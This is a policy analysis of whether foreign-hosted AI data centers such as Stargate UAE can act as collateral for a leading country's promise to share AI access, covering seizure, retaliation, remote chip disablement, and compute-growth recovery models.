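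Insurance could weaken a data center pledge. Leicht counts on AI companies to lobby for their foreign customers' access, but a company that expects an insurer to cover a seized data center has less reason to lobby. The leading AI country's economy would still bear the loss if the insurers were based there, but they might be based elsewhere, such as in London.

The case also gives some reason to doubt that collateral deters. Western governments imposed sanctions even though Western companies had about $10 billion of aircraft within Russia's reach. Nobody had put the aircraft there as a pledge, and officials may not have expected Russia to keep them. The amount was small compared with what the governments were trying to achieve, and private companies stood to lose it.

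### What a seized data center would be worth

A data center could wear out slowly, as the aircraft did. Suppose a tenth of its working chips failed every year and the host couldn't buy replacements. About two thirds would still work after four years (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and technicians could strip the dead servers for parts. Smugglers might supply more, though the parts would come mostly from the leader's own supply chain. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data.

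Chips also lose value as larger sites are built, whereas an airliner carries as many passengers in 2026 as it did in 2022. If the record for the largest AI site kept doubling every seven months, a site that held the record when it was seized would be less than a hundredth the size of the largest one four years later.

A host that seized the data center would get the chips but probably not the leader's model, because the leader would try to erase or encrypt the weights before the police reached the servers. Unless the leader could disable the chips remotely, the host could still use them to run models whose weights are public, train smaller models of its own, or do scientific computing. That would be worth something to a country that had just lost access to better models, but much less than what the leader had promised.

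Russia's airlines, by contrast, needed exactly what Russia took. W (the value of taking the asset) was therefore high, while C (the cost of taking it) was low because the West had already imposed severe sanctions, leaving little future cooperation to protect. A host state that has lost only its access to AI models would usually still have a great deal to lose by seizing the data center.

### Retaliation

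When the Dutch government intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China, a stronger country, responded quickly. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions, because he feared that its technology and production would move to China. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the Chinese chief executive.

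The Dutch minister didn't have to seize anything or interrupt production. But four days after his order, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers in several countries soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing exemptions in November, after talks with the United States, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's suspension of Nexperia's chief executive stayed in force.

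The Netherlands had legal control of a company whose products it couldn't finish without China. A state that seized a data center would be in a similar position if the leader still controlled spare parts, software and the next generation of chips. Retaliation also hit carmakers uninvolved in the dispute, so a host considering action would have to expect complaints from its friends as well as the leader.

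But the Dutch minister kept his order in place for seven weeks under heavy pressure and suspended it only after China had started to let chips through, so the example doesn't show that a host always gives in. Both sides used measures they could reverse, which made it easier to back down.

### Would a Gulf state act?

The UAE could seize or shut down the data center faster than almost any other host could, because only a few people would need to agree. One of them, Sheikh Tahnoun, controls the company that probably owns the chips. But the UAE would be defying the United States, which has troops at Al Dhafra and supplies the Patriot and THAAD missiles that the UAE relies on for air defence. After the Iranian attacks of 2026, delays in resupplying those missiles could matter more to the Emirati government than any AI model.

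The United States could also punish the UAE without making a new decision, by letting G42's approval to buy chips lapse in April 2027. The data centers already running would age while the campus around them stayed half empty.

A temporary shutdown may still be worthwhile for the UAE, even though it provides no compute, because it might restore the lost access. Suppose that access is worth 30 to the UAE and that it would lose 5 by shutting the data center down. A shutdown is then worthwhile on average if the UAE thinks it has more than a one in six chance of working. If the United States threatens to withhold missiles, the loss might rise to 40, and a shutdown wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.

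Doing nothing would also hurt the UAE, which would lose the promised access and show the leader that it could withhold more. If the UAE were also acting as a trustee for countries such as Kenya, they would stop relying on it. But these losses would build up over years, while American retaliation could begin the same week as a seizure or shutdown. A government under military threat would therefore probably tolerate a great deal before taking either step.

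A host government would also have good reason to wait before seizing a data center. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted about three weeks. A host that had seized a data center in the first week would have badly damaged its relations with Washington over access that was about to return. Quinn Emanuel considers nationalization unusual in established markets and expects governments to apply pressure more often through permits, grid access and ownership rules. A Gulf host would probably start there too, or use leverage unrelated to the data center. The UAE, for example, can make it harder for the United States to get the Emirati bases and investment it wants.

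### Would a group of allies act?

European and Asian allies would move more slowly. Ministers would have to agree on an order, companies could challenge it in independent courts, and American operators run many of the sites. The European Union has had a law for joint responses to economic coercion since 2023, but its procedure takes months. Germany, Japan and South Korea also host American troops and rely on American protection, so they share some of the UAE's worries.

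Allies can nevertheless gain by acting together even when each would lose by acting alone. Suppose each of five allies would gain 20 by acting against the data centers on its soil but lose 5 directly, and the leader can inflict a total of 35 in damage in retaliation. An ally that acts alone loses 40 to gain 20, so it shouldn't act. If all five act and the damage is spread evenly, each loses only 12 and comes out ahead. Three allies are enough, but with only two, each would lose 22.5.

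No ally wants to go first. If each expects the others to stay out, its best choice is to stay out too, even though they would all be better off if they all acted. The leader would try to encourage them to stay out by offering one or two of them a private deal. It might also be able to punish five countries about as easily as one, for example with tariffs, although punishing five would hurt its own economy more.

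A group of allies could also retaliate in ways the UAE can't. China had leverage in the Nexperia dispute because it controlled a stage of production that was hard to replace, and the allies control several such stages in AI hardware. The World Economic Forum notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. The UAE mainly supplies money, land and electricity, which the leader could find elsewhere if it had time.

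Withholding machines and memory would slow the leader's growth but leave its existing chips running, so the effect would take months to appear. Cutting power to the pledged sites would stop them the same day. Allies that did both could impose an immediate loss and make the lost compute harder to replace, as long as the leader still needed their factories.

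## Can the leader make the pledged compute useless from a distance?

The host state's police can enter a data center, but the company that operates it can often control the servers from another continent. Its engineers can log in, delete the models, lock the machines and close the accounts of users in the host state. Most of this needs no new technology, and many hosts would struggle to prevent it. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes governments across Latin America, Africa and most of Asia that provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and the models.

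| The leader's means | Available today? | How fast it works | What the host can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing models or refusing new ones | Yes | Hours | Keep running old models, if it holds the weights |
| Closing accounts and management software | Yes | Minutes to hours | Install its own software, which takes time |
| Ending updates and licences | Yes | Months, or days if the software checks its licence online | Keep old versions running offline |
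| Blocking spare parts | Yes | Months to years | Stockpile, reuse or smuggle parts |
| Stopping the chips themselves | Nvidia denies that its chips allow it | Seconds to days | Cut the network, unless the chips need permission to keep running |

### Withdrawing the models

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how quickly a leader can act. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 12:25 a.m., Fortune had reported that the company was disabling both models for everyone. 9to5Mac reported that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error and new ones used another model.

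Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. A host state that relies on an AI company's goodwill should expect the company to object publicly but still switch the model off.

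*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit soon after the order, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it. Losing a model that a country had used for years would do much more damage.

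The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. In-country transfer matters to a host state because it covers passing a model from one party to another inside the same foreign country. A company in Abu Dhabi that already held a copy could have broken American law by giving it to another company there, though the law could not have stopped the copy from working. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary wrote that officials had spent the previous two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

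The order didn't apply to any chips, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A host with a gigawatt of compute would have kept all of it but lost access to two of the best models to run on it.

### Closing accounts and management software

A data center also needs software that controls who can use it, divides jobs among thousands of chips and reroutes work when a chip fails. If the operator withdraws this software, the host's engineers have to install a replacement before they can do much with the site.

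The best-known dispute over a supplier's power to cut someone off involves Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025. Khan lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to a Swiss provider. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that ICC staff said Microsoft had cancelled his email address.

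Microsoft gives a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, but he would not explain how Khan had lost his email, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The ICC declined to comment. In February 2026, another Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When one MP objected that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanctions, Milward replied, "We did", and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

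Both versions are worrying for a host state. If Microsoft closed the account, American sanctions took effect inside a foreign institution through its supplier. If the ICC closed it, the court cut off its own prosecutor, perhaps because it feared losing more.

About two weeks before the report on Khan, Microsoft had promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. If it lost, European partners would keep the services running, using backup copies of its code from a secure store in Switzerland. The partners would have the legal right to use that code.

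A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that Microsoft's promise to go to court was now binding in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. Microsoft had also arranged for Delos Cloud, a German provider, to help maintain services in a crisis. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel did not mention the Swiss store.

These promises would help most in a slow dispute. A court might suspend an order within days, but Anthropic's customers lost their models within hours. The Swiss code would help only if the partners had engineers who could run it, and it would become outdated without Microsoft's updates. A Dutch critic quoted in NL Times says it is no use to customers, because it "doesn’t change the geopolitical facts".

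Companies also cut off services without an order from Washington. In September 2025, Microsoft told Israel's defence ministry that it was disabling some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services, after evidence from Microsoft's own business records supported parts of a newspaper investigation. The ministry had been using storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore cut off selected services that one customer was using in a third country without disrupting its other customers there.

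A host can protect itself by running systems that don't need a connection to the supplier. Milward told the MPs that one Microsoft product could run disconnected for a period, for certain kinds of work. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe AI models that run on a customer's own servers with no outside connection. But an AI company would be reluctant to put its newest weights on servers it couldn't monitor, so a disconnected site would probably run older models.

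Cutting customers off would also be bad for business. Milward pointed out that a company that willingly did so "would not have a business for very long". *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that a cutoff of cloud services would be a far bigger escalation than tariffs and would drive Europeans away from American technology. It also mentions statements that services would continue for at least six months after such a decision, which would leave time for diplomacy. But this restraint depends on the leader still wanting foreign customers, and a sharing promise most needs protection when the leader no longer needs them.

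American officials may also see the power to cut customers off as an advantage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) advised the US government to favour American-run cloud services over chip sales in countries that aren't close allies. A cloud provider can check its customers, record roughly how they use the chips and revoke their access, whereas selling the chips gives up "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders".

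No choice of owner for the pledged chips makes the site both the best hostage and the most useful to the host after a breach. The site works better as a hostage if an American company owns the chips, but that company can also lock the host out. If a firm like G42 owns the chips and runs them with its own software, the host could do much more with them after a breach.

### Updates, parts and the chips themselves

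Ending software updates takes effect slowly, because software usually keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, although it becomes easier to hack and may not run newer models. Blocking spare parts is even slower, as Russia's airlines found with their Western jets. A licence that must be renewed online is more dangerous to the host, since it can expire within days.

The fastest method would be a kill switch built into the chip. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. A host state has little choice but to trust Nvidia's denial or test the chips itself.

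Some American lawmakers want chips to reveal where they are. As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips for export. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

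With a location check, the leader would know if the host had moved the chips and could then refuse those chips updates or licences, though the check itself doesn't stop a chip from running.

If the leader does get a way to stop chips, its design will affect whether the host can defeat it. The host can block a stop command by cutting the data cables before it arrives. But if the chips needed regular permission to keep running, like the "continue" messages in Plan A, cutting the cables would only hurt the host by blocking those permissions. A host that took over such a site might have only hours or days of computing left before the last permission expired.

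*Part III* of a series on chip security (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. It warns that a bloc of countries building this processor for another bloc's chips could deliberately build in flaws and use them to restrict those chips. One remedy is to give each chip two such processors, one from each bloc, and to lock the chip if they disagree. This would keep either bloc from secretly loosening the rules. But either bloc could presumably still stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, so the design would protect a host better against cheating than against having its chips disabled.

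Testing would not fully reassure the host either. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who tested one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the leader put the same hidden flaw in every chip, inspectors could find it by testing a single chip, but only if they could recognise it.

### What disablement does to collateral and to a hostage

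Disabling the compute remotely makes it useless as collateral. Suppose, as before, that taking the site is worth 20 to the host (W) and costs it 10 (C). If the leader locks the chips and deletes the models, W might fall to 2, the value of the building, cooling equipment and power connection. The host would then lose more than it gained by seizing the site. Partners who helped the leader in return for its promise would also lose their compensation, and that compensation was the main reason to prefer collateral to a hostage.

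Remote locking does much less to weaken the data center's role as a hostage. If the leader's loss from losing the site is 100 (L), that loss is about the same whether the police cut the power or the leader's own engineers lock the chips. If the leader locks them before the host acts, it only inflicts on itself the loss that the host was threatening. Locking them after a seizure stops the host from using them but doesn't give the leader its data center back.

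The leader could try to lock out only the host's users and keep the chips working for its own users. But the host could then cut the power, which doesn't require control over the software. Remote disablement therefore can't protect the leader's own use of the site.

Locking the chips, unlike destroying them, also leaves the two sides something to bargain over. If the leader can unlock them, the site may still be worth close to 100 to the leader, though hardly anything to the host. The host could offer to return the site in exchange for the promised access. Both would gain from a deal, though the leader would want to check for tampering first and might refuse on principle.

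### Moving the work out first

Microsoft said in its 2025 commitments that its data centers are not "on wheels", and Milward repeated the phrase to the MPs. But the leader can still move the work inside them elsewhere over the network. If it does this before breaking its promise, the data centers lose much of their value as collateral.

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, so the weights come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would carry them home in 160 seconds. Ten petabytes of customer records and training data, 5,000 times as much, would take a little over nine days. A leader might then proceed like this:

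| Time | The leader's move | What the host would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Copies the newest weights home | Almost nothing |
| Days 1–10 | Copies its data and sends users' requests to other sites | Falling use of the site |
| Day 11 | Withdraws the promised access and locks the chips | The loss of access |
| Day 12 | Keeps working elsewhere after the host cuts the power | Little effect on the leader's services |
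| Months 18–24 | Opens a replacement site | Perhaps a press release |

The last row uses Leicht's benchmark for building a large data center, and the next section covers how fast the leader could rebuild. The leader can move its files in days, but replacing the chips takes many months, so moving the work avoids only part of the loss.

L includes the harm from a sudden interruption, such as a ruined training run, lost data and error messages for customers, and the loss of the chips' capacity until the leader can replace it. Suppose these are 30 and 70. If the host acts with probability 0.5 and the leader gains 40 by breaking its promise, the expected loss of 50 deters the leader. After the leader spends ten days copying files, only the 70 remains, so the expected loss falls to 35 and no longer deters it. If spare chips elsewhere could take over half the work, the expected loss would fall to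 17.5.

The second reduction may be hard to achieve. AI companies are short of chips and don't keep a gigawatt of capacity idle. A leader that emptied a large site would have to run its remaining services more slowly or postpone some training. But it could postpone the least valuable work, and it would lose little by preparing. If the site is worth 10 a year to the leader, it loses about 0.8 by leaving the site unused for a month.

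Some of the preparation may be unnecessary, because a careful operator keeps copies of its weights in several places from the start, if only to guard against fire. The host's leverage then comes from the chips and from any work that would be expensive to interrupt, not from the weights on the site.

A tenant can leave even more easily. If OpenAI rents the chips at a site, it can leave when its lease ends without abandoning any hardware, and the owner has to find another customer. The leader could wait until then to break its promise.

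### Could the host see it coming?

A host state might notice the leader preparing to leave. Its grid company knows how much power the site draws each hour, and its telecoms companies can measure how much data flows out but cannot read encrypted data. Officials could also watch whether the operator still orders spare parts, renews contracts, hires technicians and installs its newest models there.

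Copying the weights would be nearly impossible to spot. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry about 1.1 petabytes a day, so 2 terabytes of weights would be less than 0.2% of a busy day's traffic. A long fall in power use would be easier to see, but it could have many innocent causes, such as a training run ending, the operator replacing old servers, or customers switching to a model that runs elsewhere.

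Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that the leader is preparing to break its promise. Power use falls sharply in 80% of such months, but also in 10% of ordinary ones. When the host sees a sharp fall, the chance that the leader is preparing a breach is

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%.

A host that seized the site every time would be wrong about six times in seven. The leader would then have to expect seizure even if it behaved well, which would weaken its reason to keep the promise. But if the host waited for proof, the important work might already be gone.

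The leader can also fake activity by leaving the chips to run pointless calculations. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a gigawatt site costs about $37 million a month in electricity, roughly a thousandth of the cost of building it. To detect this, the host would need to know which jobs were running, perhaps through a system like the one that lets American officials watch G42's customers. An AI company would be unwilling to show a foreign government that much of its work.

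A gradual move would be even harder to interpret in a region at war. After the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, any American company with computing in the Gulf had a good reason to copy its data and shift important work elsewhere. The UAE could have seen work leave a site over the following months without learning anything about whether Washington meant to keep a promise.

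## How long does the pledge last if the leader can build elsewhere?

A leader that has moved its work out of the host state still loses the chips there, but only until it makes up for them with new chips elsewhere. At the growth rates of late 2026, a leader that lost a tenth of its compute would be back at its old level in five or six weeks. Even if the leader loses no chips, the pledge shrinks as the leader's total compute grows. If a data center stays the same size, its share of the leader's compute halves in about nine months.

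### The share and the recovery time

These numbers come from a simple model in which the leader's total compute grows by the same factor every year. The *continuous growth rate*, g, is the natural logarithm of that factor. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. After t years, total compute is eᵍᵗ times its starting level.

The pledged compute may grow too, at its own continuous rate, h. If nobody adds chips to the site, h is 0. The pledged share is the pledged compute divided by the total, so it shrinks at the difference between the two rates and halves every

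ln 2 ÷ (g − h) years.

If g is 0.92 and h is 0, the share halves in 0.69 ÷ 0.92 years, or about nine months. If the site doubled in size every year, the share would take about three years to halve.

Now suppose the host state shuts the site down and the leader loses a share s of its compute. The loss may also slow the leader's growth, perhaps because it pays for new chips with what the old ones earn. The leader then has 1 − s of its former compute, growing at rate g, and getting back to 1 takes

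−ln(1 − s) ÷ g years.

Alternatively, the leader has already ordered its new chips and they arrive on schedule. Without the loss, its compute would be eᵍᵗ times the old level after t years. With the loss, it is eᵍᵗ − s. The leader is back at its old level when eᵍᵗ equals 1 + s, which takes

ln(1 + s) ÷ g years.

| Share lost | Recovery if the loss slows growth | Recovery if deliveries continue unchanged |
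|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8.4 months |

The growth rate of 2.5-fold a year comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It is the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter since 2024, whereas the model's growth rate is for the total computing power. After a few years of steady growth, the two rates are nearly the same because old chips make up little of the total. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, chips from the last two years account for 84% of all the compute ever sold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a similar figure, with compute capacity growing 2.6-fold over a year.

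Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate (g ≈ 1.19), losing a tenth would set the leader back about one month by either formula, and losing half would set it back seven months by one and four by the other. Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the leader would need about three months to recover a lost tenth.

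Recovery here means regaining the old total, but by then the leader would have had more compute without the loss. If the loss slows its growth, the leader permanently trails its original path by the full recovery time. If deliveries continue unchanged, the delay shrinks, and a year after losing a tenth of its compute, the leader would be about two weeks behind.

### Stargate UAE as a test case

Stargate UAE's size is a realistic value to use in the formulas, though nobody planned the project as security for a promise to share. The loss can be measured against OpenAI's compute or against total US compute.

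OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The first phase of Stargate UAE, at 253,000, would be 15% of that, but it wasn't running then and OpenAI has grown since. If its computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would have 4.4 million at the end of 2026 and 10.9 million in January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be ready.

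The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by an estimate from Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia had sold over 13 million by then, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That was about two thirds of the compute in use worldwide, by the figures in *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the world had roughly 20 million. (An earlier Epoch AI estimate for late 2025 was 15 million.) *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which gives the 14 million. Counting by owner gives nearly the same total, since five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's compute, by Epoch AI's count. If the American total grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 36 million at the end of 2026 and 90 million in January 2028.

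| Stargate UAE | Share of OpenAI's compute | OpenAI's recovery time | Share of US compute | US recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, end of 2026 (253,000) | 6% | 3 weeks | 0.7% | 3 days |
| Full gigawatt, January 2028 (2.02 million) | 19% | 2.2 to 2.7 months | 2.2% | 9 days |

These totals are extrapolations, and they may be too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the world's 60 or so largest AI data centers have 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of all deployed compute. That would put the world total at 44 million in July 2026, although the 12 million includes sites still under construction. OpenAI may also be growing faster than the market, since its compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it keeps quadrupling each year, the full gigawatt will be 7% of its compute in January 2028, and OpenAI could recover from the loss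 in less than three weeks.

For a promise made by the US government, America's total compute matters more. If OpenAI lost Stargate UAE, its American competitors would carry on, and the US would still have about seven times as much compute as China, which has received about 10% of the world's compute since 2022. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, about as much compute as all of Stargate UAE.

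Stargate UAE also won't stand out for long among individual data centers. Epoch AI's November dashboard lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.112 million in Epoch's separate entry for that site. Epoch also expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, nearly twice as many as Stargate UAE.

Stargate UAE's share of OpenAI's compute would rise during the expansion, because going from 253,000 to 2.02 million in 13 months means an h of about 1.9, twice g. Once the expansion is complete, h drops to 0 unless G42 adds chips or replaces the old ones. Without new chips, the share would fall from 19% in January 2028 to about 9% by October and 3% two years after completion.

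### A new site takes two years

The leader can recover in three weeks, even though a large data center takes about two years to build, because it already has other sites under construction when the loss happens. If sites take two years and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the leader is building more than five times as much capacity as it is running (2.5² − 1 = 5.25). Some of that capacity opens every month, so the leader regains its old total from sites it would have opened anyway, though it had planned other uses for them.

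Replacing the lost site on top of everything already planned would take much longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates how long data centers take to go from project approval to running chips. The estimate is based on completed and announced projects and excludes the time needed to obtain land and its permits.

| Country | Months from approval to running chips |
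|---|---|
| UAE (before any delay from the Iran war) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| Britain | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The American figure matches Leicht's benchmark of 18 to 24 months and Epoch AI's 2.1 years for a gigawatt site. A company in a hurry can open part of a site sooner, as at Stargate Abilene, where the first 147 megawatts took 13 months.

Suppose the leader loses a tenth of its compute for two years. The missing chips would have done about 3.5% of all its computing in that time. The share is small because the rest of the fleet meanwhile grows more than sixfold.

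A leader that plans its breach can avoid even this. It could approve an extra site at home two years ahead and open it in the week it stops sharing. The host state would struggle to distinguish that site from dozens of other large American projects built for ordinary commercial reasons.

Slow construction in the host state makes the pledge smaller before it begins. If companies approved a German site and an American one on the same day, the German one would open 18 months after the American one. American compute would grow about fourfold in that time, so the German site's share would be a quarter of what it would have been if both had opened together. A prolonged conflict in the Gulf could have a similar effect, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a scenario in which one delays Emirati construction by a year. If Stargate UAE opened a year late with the same number of chips, it would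 provide about 7% of OpenAI's compute instead of 19%, though newer chips could make up part of the difference.

### What could slow the leader's recovery

In the model, chips keep arriving, but in practice the allies that supply lithography machines and memory could slow them down. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and it makes most of its chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

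Suppose the leader receives only a fraction f of the new compute it expected. The recovery time becomes

ln(1 + s/f) ÷ g years.

If the leader loses a tenth of its compute and its deliveries fall to a tenth of what it had planned, recovery takes nine months instead of five weeks, and if deliveries stop, it never recovers.

MacAskill proposes putting half of a joint project's compute outside the United States. At 2.5-fold growth, losing that half would set the United States back five to nine months, which is a long time but perhaps not long enough to deter a government that expects permanent dominance. If the same allies also cut deliveries to the United States to a tenth of their usual level, recovery would take almost two years. The allies would have to act quickly, because withholding new lithography machines doesn't stop the ones already running in Taiwan or Arizona.

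Power can be as scarce as chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Companies already have a strong incentive to build as fast as they can, so a leader that had lost a site couldn't easily speed up its other projects by offering more money. It could move those projects to the front of the queues for permits and grid connections, but new transformers and power lines would still take time.

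Money also limits how fast the leader can build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on investment than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that speeding up the buildout further would require dramatic economic changes, with AI investment already close to $1 trillion a year. These limits make it hard for the leader to add a replacement site, but it can still regain its old total, which requires only that the present buildout continue.

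### Old chips

The pledged chips also age. Companies replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They stop using the chips for their best models sooner. Epoch AI found in a March 2025 analysis that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. For notable models of all sizes, the median was closer to two years.

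In the model, ageing makes h negative. If the site lost a fifth of its working compute every year and nobody replaced it, h would be about −0.22 and the pledged share would halve every seven months instead of every nine. Most of the decline therefore comes from the growth of the leader's other compute, and maintaining the old chips would slow it only a little.

Counting in H100-equivalents may understate how fast a site ages, because the unit leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a great deal for AI agents working through long tasks. Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. If the leader's capacity to run agents grows at the faster rate, a host state's inference site halves as a share of that capacity every five and a half months.

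Replacing the site also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Stargate UAE should cost $37.9 billion. If the cost of the whole site fell as fast as the cost of chips, the same compute would cost about $17 billion after two years and less than $8 billion after four. Buildings and substations don't get cheaper that quickly, but newer chips do more work per watt, so the leader would need fewer buildings and substations.

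### When a small pledge is still worth something

A leader that loses 5% of its compute will drop its least valuable work first, so the damage depends on how valuable that work is. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, each worth 1 on average. When compute is plentiful, the last 5 units might be running jobs worth 0.1 each, so the leader loses 0.5 of value without them. When compute is scarce, the leader runs only important jobs, and the last 5 units might be worth 0.8 each. It then loses 4, eight times as much value for the same share of compute.

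Compute seems scarce. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of chips to process them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the initial revenue of a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a gigawatt site would earn almost $2 billion a month. Losing that revenue for the two years it takes to build a replacement would cost about $48 billion, more than the site itself costs.

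A loss of $24 billion a year is huge for a company, but it is less than 0.1% of American GDP. It might deter Washington from delaying allies' access to a new model by a few months to help an American exporter, but it would hardly deter a government that believed exclusive control of AI would decide the balance of power for the rest of the century. Scarcity also doesn't make the host state more likely to act.

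A single company could also get around the shortage by outbidding other businesses for chips that are already running. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's total. Other businesses used the rest for cloud services, advertising and smaller models. If OpenAI lost a site and outbid some of them, it would pay more and a retailer or a bank would wait longer for compute, but OpenAI might recover as fast as it could sign contracts. The national loss would be just as large, but more companies would share it.

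### If AI speeds up research and construction

AI could shorten all these timescales. It already does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip supply hasn't accelerated in the same way, and quarterly sales are still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Research may speed up well before chipmaking and construction do, because writing software doesn't require a new factory or a grid connection.

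Losing compute would hurt the leader most in that period, because its models would be improving quickly, it couldn't get more chips any faster than before, and a rival might be only months behind. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht discussed the fear that a country with exclusive use of the best models for four to twelve months could gain a lasting advantage in research and software. If the leader is four months ahead, a one-month delay would shrink its lead by a quarter.

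The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the explosion would take a year with all of the leader's compute.

| Share of compute lost at the start | Extra time needed |
|---|---|
| 2% (roughly Stargate UAE's share of US compute in January 2028) | 5 days |
| 10% | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 2.7 months |
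| 50% | 7.5 months |

A government that thought it was in a close race would probably keep sharing to avoid losing seven months, and might do so to avoid losing even one. But it would need to believe that the host state would act, and that its rival would still be close when that happened. The table also leaves out any compute the leader could replace during that year, so it overstates the delay if new chips keep arriving.

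Better software can also substitute for chips. If research halved the number of chips needed for a given task every month, a leader that had lost half its compute could do as much as before after one month, without buying more chips. It could still do less than if it had kept all its compute, but a rival without the new software could also do less than it would have with it.

Later, AI might also speed up the physical work, with robots building the factories and data centers. If the leader's compute then doubled every month, the leader would recover from losing a tenth of it in four or five days, and from losing half within a month. A pledge that started at 25% of the leader's compute and stayed the same size would fall below 1% within five months. Shutting down the pledged data centers would then barely slow the leader, even if a year earlier it could have made the leader lose the race.

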